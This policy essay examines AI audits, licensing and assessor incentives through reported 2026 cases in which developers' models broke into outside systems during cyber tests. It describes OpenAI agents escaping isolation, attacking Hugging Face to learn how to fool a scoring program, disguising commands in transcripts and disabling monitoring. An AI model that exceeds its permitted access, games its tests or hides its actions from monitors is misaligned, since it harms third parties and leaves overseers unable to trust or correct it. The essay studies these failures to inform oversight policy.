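Other test results are less reliable. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If a law had set a maximum for this measure, officials would have had no reliable figure to compare with the limit.

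Small choices in a test's design can change its result. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that a score may depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the answers. A model may handle a user's first message well but give harmful help by the fifth, which a test of single questions would miss. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

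Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers have begun to test throughout development instead of relying on one check before launch.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Each break-in happened while the developer or its contractor was testing the model's hacking skills, and nobody had asked the model to attack a real target.

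OpenAI traces its case to May, when it was training research models it did not plan to release. Copies of the models, working as independent agents, found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious it was. They had the affected system repaired, and the hacking tests resumed.

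The agents soon got out again. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. The outside investigation that followed covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it left out the signs missed in May.

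A licence that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model that did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. An Anthropic spokesperson said more generally in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, which took the comment from Axios.

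OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one case, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

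The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading too much into so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

Irregular also ran the tests that led to the Meta and Google cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta break-in, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

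In these cases the testing did harm. Developers often switch off safeguards during a test to find out what the model could do without them. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. A law that required more tests before release, without rules on how to run them, could therefore cause more accidents of this kind.

### Checks before internal use

Medicines law deals with a similar problem, because a drug trial can injure volunteers. In the United States, every experimental drug needs authorization before trials begin, long before the company applies to sell it. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer starts a risky test or lets a new model use tools inside the company.

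OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, an organised argument with evidence about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

How much such a check would have caught depends on what it covered. OpenAI had already tested the sealed environment, but its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. An inspector who looked only at the environment would probably have approved it, while one who asked about monitoring would have learned that OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI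 made it after studying the incident and improving its methods.

In Anthropic's case, a simpler check would have been enough, such as trying to reach the internet from the test machines before the tests began. The same check would probably have prevented the break-in in the Meta case. Since Irregular was an outside tester, any rule requiring this check has to cover assessors' machines as well as developers'. A government that licenses assessors could make safe testing a condition of the licence.

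*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think developers have often not applied safeguards to models used internally.

Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. Tests without that access are less likely to harm third parties, but they are also less like the conditions in which customers will use the model, so they may miss more risks.

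### Reassessment after changes

Reassessment is the most direct way to deal with certificates going out of date. A rule could require developers to repeat the relevant tests when they give a model new tools, train it further or remove a safeguard. The rule would need some limit, since developers make small changes constantly. One option is to require new tests only when a change could plausibly affect a danger the certificate covers.

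Reviews on a fixed timetable might have missed the OpenAI case. The first known message between its agents dates from 12 May, and the intrusion into Hugging Face came 60 days later, on 11 July, so a review every three months could have fallen before or after the whole episode. A review triggered by events would have had a better chance of catching it, because the restart of testing after the July repairs was an obvious time for one. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on, which an assessor following the training might have noticed.

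Assessors can also watch a model in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do outside tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling can show that a known safeguard has weakened, but it may come too late to stop an attack that needs to succeed only once.

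Small samples also miss rare events. If an assessor had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random, the sample would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six break-ins. To catch rare and serious failures, a developer needs to monitor every run automatically, and the assessor needs to check that the monitoring works.

### Incident reports

Reports of accidents and near misses at one company can help other companies. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. If Anthropic had discovered and reported the April break-in immediately, Irregular might have closed the open connections before the Google test in May.

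A duty to report would not have brought this about on its own, because Anthropic did not know what had happened. The two victims it was able to contact had not noticed anything either. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period would start only when a developer learned of an incident. A reporting rule therefore works best alongside a duty to search test records for incidents, with penalties for developers that avoid looking.

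In the OpenAI case, a report in late May could have let officials or an assessor ask why agents were reaching the internet. But the internal team would have had to recognise that what it saw was an incident and pass it on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. A clear definition of a near miss would make such failures less likely.

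Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the FRONTIER Act. Their point fits Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's less well, since Hugging Face had noticed and disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI said anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, though, outsiders might not have learned whose models were behind it.

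### The power to withdraw a model

A power to withdraw released models would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would also cover internal use, so such an order could have stopped the tests, but only if officials had known about the signs in May or early July. The agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems by the time OpenAI's alarm went off.

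The power is more useful against a danger that users discover after release. Suppose customers find that a new combination of tools lets a model carry out attacks that it never completed in testing. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can switch off the tools or the whole model within hours, whereas a drug company has to get tablets back from pharmacies and patients. The developer can also search its records for other customers who used the same method. It can do neither with copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

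Officials may hesitate to withdraw a model once hospitals and businesses depend on it. They would have more options if they could also restrict one feature or return customers to an earlier version, but they need some power to act on what they learn. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticizes a plan on this point because the government would review models before release but might not be able to block them. Hatheway wants independent laboratories to test models both before and after release.

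Drug companies can also leave follow-up studies undone once a medicine is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further research. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by issuing certificates or licences that expire automatically unless the developer has done the promised tests.

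## Who chooses, pays and disciplines the assessor

An assessor that has seen all the evidence can still write too favorable a report. In most schemes the developer chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that reports problems may lose a client. Whether it reports them anyway depends partly on what it would lose by keeping quiet.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an assessor finds a serious weakness, and the developer wants it left out of the report. Write *q* for the chance that the developer takes its business elsewhere if the assessor refuses, and *F* for the fee. Write *c* for the chance that someone catches a lenient report, and *P* for the penalty that follows. An assessor that cares only about money gains from leniency when

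*qF* > *cP*.

In an invented example, an assessor that refuses to certify a model has a 50 percent chance of losing a $5 million fee, so refusing costs it $2.5 million on average. If it is lenient instead, it has a 2 percent chance of being caught and fined $50 million, which costs it $1 million on average. Leniency no longer costs less than refusing once the chance of being caught reaches 5 percent, when its average cost is also $2.5 million.

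Small changes to the example move that figure a long way.

| Change to the example | Chance of being caught at which leniency stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The client is worth five years of fees | 25% |
| The assessor can afford to pay only $10 million | 25% |
| The penalty comes ten years later, discounted at 10 percent a year | About 13% |
| The developer cannot replace the assessor | Leniency never pays |

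Many assessors care about more than money, which makes them more honest than the formula predicts. But assessors can also be lenient unintentionally. Psychological research by Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. Higher penalties may do little to reduce this bias.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

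The best evidence that better incentives make assessors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most hire and pay a private firm to do it. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the usual cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

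Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and a random half of the plants in each region entered a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
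- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 percent.
- From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on how accurate these visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just inside it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such false reports. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so a better choice of auditors cannot explain the result. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

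Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. We also have two reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. First, an engineer who remeasures a chimney can expect roughly the same reading, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Second, the regulator in Gujarat often punished plants when it had evidence of a violation, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audits became honest. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no explicit penalty for ignoring an assessor's recommendation, so an honest report might change less.

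### Credit ratings, aircraft and implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate bundles of home loans, and an agency that refused the top rating could lose the work to a competitor. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Agencies also misjudged the housing market, as many investors did, so the fees were not the only cause of the bad ratings. But research by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

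Adding competitors may make ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined Fitch's growth from about a tenth of the corporate ratings market to about a third. In industries where Fitch gained more ground, its two older rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. The study was observational, so Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. After allowing for such differences between industries, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence is a reason to be wary of competition between assessors, but it does not prove that competition lowers their standards.

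The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees, as it did for the 737 MAX. The MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Boeing made that software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did certification work and answered the question reported undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who does this work and making it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with the people doing it.

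Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants with a European safety mark while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. European law required PIP to hire a private certifier, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to check PIP's quality system, and PIP's staff hid the silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time at least about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A newer European regulation requires surprise visits at least once every five years. TÜV Rheinland may have been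 deceived rather than lenient, but it also had little reason to look harder than the law required.

### Licensed assessors in a market

Despite this history, several influential proposals for AI rely on private assessors that compete for developers' business. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the proposals' argument that private assessors are closer to the technology than officials are, and that competition will maintain their quality.

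Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency and invent better ways of checking models. A regulator that fails to achieve the required results can lose its licence.

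Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Certified developers would get a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a fraudster used a certified model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but normally not the developer. The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in.

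Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient assessor. Under his remedy, if the commission finds that an assessor ignored violations, it can revoke the assessor's licence, and every developer the assessor certified loses its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax assessor that also certifies careless companies. Ball calls this a blunt instrument that the commission should use only for serious misconduct. That bluntness may weaken the threat, because officials will hesitate to strip protection from several companies for one company's failings.

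The safe harbour makes the certificate more valuable to the developer, which gives the developer more reason to put pressure on the assessor. It also prevents some of the lawsuits that might have revealed a lenient assessment. Ball offers softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, or letting victims sue but presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care. Either version would make a lenient certificate worth less in the most serious cases.

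Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that companies that choose to have an IVO assess them would gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". The July FRONTIER Act removes that choice for the largest developers and gives them no safe harbour.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that such a market would fail for the same reason as the market for credit ratings. He expects that IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete for clients on speed and price. The rating agencies also had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while refusing to take part would have lost them business immediately. He adds that the accountants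 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. With a penalty that small, leniency would be profitable in the earlier example even if the assessor were certain to be caught.

Customers might not correct this, because much of the risk from AI falls on other people. Scholl contrasts these customers with building buyers, who want strict fire inspections.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom has argued that IVOs would separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what to do. Scholl finds this unrealistic, since good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Freedman and Hadfield argue more persuasively that a legal requirement would create steady demand for assessors, and that engineers and security researchers would then build careers outside the AI companies. They also expect insurers to enter the market once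 a trusted assessor can judge the risk. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would want strict assessments, which would offset some of the pressure from developers. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest catastrophes at any price, and those are the main concern here.

Scholl also points out that assigning assessors to developers at random would remove both the pressure to please clients and the competition that is supposed to improve assessors' methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a solution, because auditors there could not win clients by being lenient but could earn more by being accurate. A government could similarly assign IVOs to developers and give more work to those whose findings held up when someone else repeated the assessment. Assessors would still compete, but to satisfy the government instead of the developer. An assessor may need months to learn how a company works,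 so fixed terms of a few years would probably suit AI better than a new draw each year.

### The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text, the developer still hires its own IVO. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it examines, and "third-party" if it has none. By that definition an IVO is a second-party assessor, despite the word "independent" in its name. The bill tries to protect the IVO's judgement in other ways.

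To show the independence that a licence requires, IVOs must report their sources of funding and revenue and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which will be hard to write. An IVO whose only business is verification will get nearly all its income from a few AI companies. Officials will have to decide whether such a firm is independent, and whether it may employ an engineer who left OpenAI last year and still owns shares in the company. Ball's suggestions for his own scheme include making staff sell such shares, keeping people with recent industry experience off assessors' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with such experience.

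The rules on fees are clearer for the yearly compliance audit than for the IVO. A developer and its compliance auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The House text does not include these bans in its section on IVOs, although the regulations on conflicts of interest could add them. Even with a fixed fee, an assessor's largest incentive to please the developer remains, because the developer can decline to renew the contract. An IVO would be better protected if it had a fixed term and only the Under Secretary could dismiss it early.

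The main punishment for a bad assessor is losing its licence. Regulations under the bill must require revocation on several grounds, such as a misleading plan, obsolete methods or a loss of independence. Another ground is that models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Officials could use this ground before a catastrophe happened, but only if somebody discovered that the safeguards were too weak.

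An IVO can keep its licence after such a failure if it had reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not make them. Without this exception, an honest assessor could lose its business because a client ignored its advice. The exception also encourages IVOs to report faults, because they can still lose their licences over faults they leave out. But IVOs may protect themselves by reporting everything. If a report recommends 200 corrections, a manager or an official may not notice the three that matter. Regulations could reduce this risk by making IVOs rank their recommendations by urgency, and by counting a buried warning as a deficiency in the assessment.

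How much the threat of revocation matters depends partly on the firm's other income. An IVO with three clients that each pay $5 million a year would lose $15 million a year, so its total loss would pass the $50 million penalty in the earlier example in the fourth year. A large accounting firm that earns tens of billions of dollars a year would hardly notice the loss of those fees, though it might worry about its reputation with other clients.

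The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over losses if a catastrophic risk materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $100 million because of a careless assessment could recover nothing from the IVO. The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent anything in their reports. It sets no fine for doing so, but the general law against lying to the federal government might apply.

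Without this immunity, few firms might apply for a licence, because a firm that earns $15 million a year could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. But Congress could attract applicants with a weaker protection that still makes careless IVOs pay, for instance by capping an IVO's liability for negligence at several times its annual fees.

Since lawsuits would rarely expose lenient reports, the government would have to find most of them itself. The July bill would let it order repeat assessments, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. Auditors there could expect a fixed share of their readings to be repeated, but the bill leaves repeats to the Under Secretary's discretion, and a busy office might order very few. In the earlier example, if an assessment had a 20 percent chance of being repeated and a repeat detected leniency half the time,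 a lenient assessor would have a 10 percent chance of being caught, twice what is needed to make leniency unprofitable.

### Who could do the work

Freedman and Hadfield write that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity companies and large audit firms, already have much of the expertise. Others are less sure that any one of these organisations has the right combination. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says the field of independent evaluators is young and does not yet amount to the infrastructure of trust that AI needs.

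Illinois will be the first to need qualified auditors, because its law requires yearly audits from 2028. In a Korea Times article, James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of a company that sells AI assurance, note that the law requires little of auditors. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant competence and share no financial interest with the developer. They don't need a licence, and no professional body can discipline them.

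Large accounting firms know how to check a company's conduct against written rules, and they can hire engineers. According to the Malackowskis, they will have difficulty fitting expertise about frontier models into methods designed for other purposes. This matters less for a compliance audit, which is close to what accountants already do, than for an adequacy assessment, which requires judging whether a safeguard would stop a skilled attacker.

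Specialist evaluation groups know how to test models but have less experience of formal audits, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis think the Illinois law forbids such relationships, but a joint research project is not necessarily a financial interest, so regulators or courts may have to decide. Some ties are personal. Miles Brundage, for example, worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates outside audits (Fortune, 2026). Former employees often know best where a company's weaknesses are, so excluding them all would make assessments more independent but less expert.

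NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, described the same trade-off. Strict independence requirements could push demand for qualified auditors above supply and raise prices, while looser ones would bring in more auditors but might make audits less effective. Anthropic told the agency that talent was concentrated inside private AI companies. Some commenters also warned that an auditor can meet every formal test of independence and still be "captured" by whoever pays.

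Certifying individual assessors might help. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training, and most agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk. But they disagreed about who should grant the certificates, and NTIA said that strict credentials could reduce the supply of assessors.

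The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hand parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, while the IVO remained responsible for the whole report. For example, an accounting firm could examine a developer's records and governance and hire a biosecurity group to test the model. However, the firm signing the report might not understand its most important findings.

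A public body could also do the assessments itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models, and the June discussion draft would have given it $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If assessing one developer cost $5 million a year, assessing five would take a quarter of that sum. Developers could not dismiss a public assessor, and it could compare safeguards across all of them. Its main problem would be recruitment, since government salaries are far below what AI companies pay. Political leaders could also press it to go easy on a favoured company, and developers can capture public regulators too.

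Whether assessors are public or private is a separate question from who pays them. The government could charge each large developer a fee and use the money to hire private assessors, which would copy the central pool in Gujarat without requiring hundreds of new officials. The July bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registration, so paying for assessors this way would require a broader fee but no new kind of power.

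### How many assessors

With only about five developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, the market for IVOs would be small, and one economic argument suggests it should be even smaller. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2005) showed in a mathematical model that honest certification can be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can provide it more cheaply than several. A certifier stays honest because it expects to lose future profits if customers stop trusting it. The more clients it has, the more it has to lose, and the less it needs to earn from each one to resist a bribe.

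Suppose an assessor would gain $3 million from a lenient report, but would always be caught and lose all its clients for five years. A single assessor with five clients would lose as much as it gained if it made a profit of $120,000 a year from each client (5 clients × 5 years × $120,000 = $3 million). If five assessors had one client each, each would need a profit of $600,000 a year to have as much to lose. Competition between them would lower prices and therefore profits, giving them less reason to stay honest.

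The argument holds only if somebody catches the dishonest certifier and its clients can then leave. If there is only one certifier, its clients can't leave, and the government might be afraid to revoke its licence. Accounting has already had a mild form of this problem. The number of large international firms fell from five to four after Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002. Three years later, American prosecutors chose not to put KPMG on trial over illegal tax shelters, partly, by most accounts, because a conviction could have left only three. A single assessor would also use a single set of methods, so if it missed a danger at one developer, it would probably miss the same danger at the others.

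Two or three IVOs, assigned to developers by the government and paid from a common pool, would probably work better than a monopoly or open competition for clients. Each would have enough work to make its licence valuable and could repeat some of the others' assessments. CAISI could keep enough staff to take over temporarily from an IVO that lost its licence, which would make the threat of revocation more credible.

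The July bill instead leaves the number of IVOs to the market. It requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new firms out and how independent the IVOs are of the industry. The first report is due within a year of enactment. Very large developers could still be waiting to hire an IVO then, so the office might have no completed assessments to examine.

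## What audits and licences add to accountability

Defenders of audits argue that an outside check is worth its cost if it makes developers take more care, or lets somebody act sooner when they don't. They accept that no assessor can prove a frontier model safe.

Audits and licences can give a developer a financial reason to run safety tests, even if nobody knows whether its model is safe. Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping a test, and would lose $50 million of business if this came out. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, skipping the test costs $500,000 on average, which is less than the saving. If a yearly audit raises the chance to 10 percent, the average cost is $5 million, and the developer does better to run the test. A licence raises the loss instead. If the developer stood to lose $500 million along with its permission to sell the model, the average cost would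 be $5 million even with a 1 percent chance of discovery.

### Checking a developer's published claims

Once a developer publishes a safety claim, outsiders can compare it with the evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but criticised the strength of the reasoning in several places.

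A second review was harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, first published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Rejecting the argument did not mean that METR considered the risk high. METR could check the argument more thoroughly than other readers because it had also seen unpublished material.

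These reviews have had a clearer effect on documents than on decisions. During a pilot in 2025, Anthropic's report and METR's review of it both went through several revisions, but no published evidence links any of the reviews to a delayed release or a new safeguard. Anthropic could also have declined the reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), although METR reviewed one section.

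### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examined the July break-in at Hugging Face. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). During six days at OpenAI, they spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ actions and written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

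The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

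The agents had also tampered with the evidence by disguising some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators saw only small experiments of this kind, but an assessor who relies on such transcripts will have to check that they are genuine.

The investigation left out much of what a regulator would want to know. Under the agreement with OpenAI, it covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned repairs would work. It also covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI says its agents compromised more of the company's systems after that date.

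The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The AI agents that did much of their reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A fuller investigation into root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's account of METR's proposal for such inquiries.

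Noting in a draft that their data were incomplete helped the investigators get more. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the draft, it gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI could have refused. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An assessor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

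### Lies, signatures and evidence

Voluntary reviewers have little protection against a developer that lies to them. In the 2025 pilot, METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. A law could make it an offence to mislead an assessor, as American securities rules already do for company officers who mislead the firm's accountants. General federal law punishes knowingly lying to the government about something important, but it might not cover a lie to a private assessor that never reaches an official. No frontier developer has yet faced a penalty for misleading an assessor, so nobody knows how much the threat of one would add to accountability.

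A law could also require a named manager to sign the developer's statements. After the Enron scandal, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. The main benefit may be that a manager who has to sign will ask more questions first. For example, an OpenAI executive who had to certify in early July that the company had no unresolved loss of control would have had a reason to ask the staff who had noticed the agents' misconduct in May.

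A manager's signature doesn't guarantee a conviction, because prosecutors must still prove what the manager knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. The voluntary reviews of AI developers provide little evidence about the effect of managers' signatures, because the assessors signed the findings and no manager had to.

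Courts can use the records these checks produce. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and deceived the public about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it is challenging.

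California says OpenAI itself admitted to more than 80 losses of control, more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state as complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If an assessor had already described these incidents in a report to officials, the state would have needed less from the company.

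A lawsuit that relies on voluntary disclosures may lead other companies to disclose less. This is a reason to require record-keeping and outside access, so that a company cannot protect itself by writing less down.

Insurers could use audit reports to set a developer's premiums, but only if their policies cover losses from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They would also require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

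### When a pass is too reassuring

The main objection is that people may treat a passed audit as proof of safety and take more risks. Suppose a hospital uses an unaudited model only to book appointments. The model has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would do $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. An audit leads the developer to halve that chance. The hospital is reassured and lets the model handle prescriptions too, where a failure would do $50 million of damage. The expected loss rises to $500,000 a year, even though the audit made the model safer.

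OpenAI's response to the lawsuit shows how a limited review can sound broader than it was. Its spokesperson said the company had published an independent report as part of its effort to understand and address the problem. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, a subject the investigators had agreed not to assess. The spokesperson did not claim that the investigators had approved the safeguards, but many people who hear of an independent report will not read its section on scope.

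Passing an audit or holding a licence could also make it harder for victims to win compensation. In American law, following a safety rule is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence, though Congress can bar claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man injured when a heart catheter burst could not sue its manufacturer under state law, because the FDA had approved the device and the statute on medical devices barred conflicting state requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection kept her award, because Congress had not barred such claims for medicines. Whether an AI licence protects developers from lawsuits would therefore depend on how legislators write the law.

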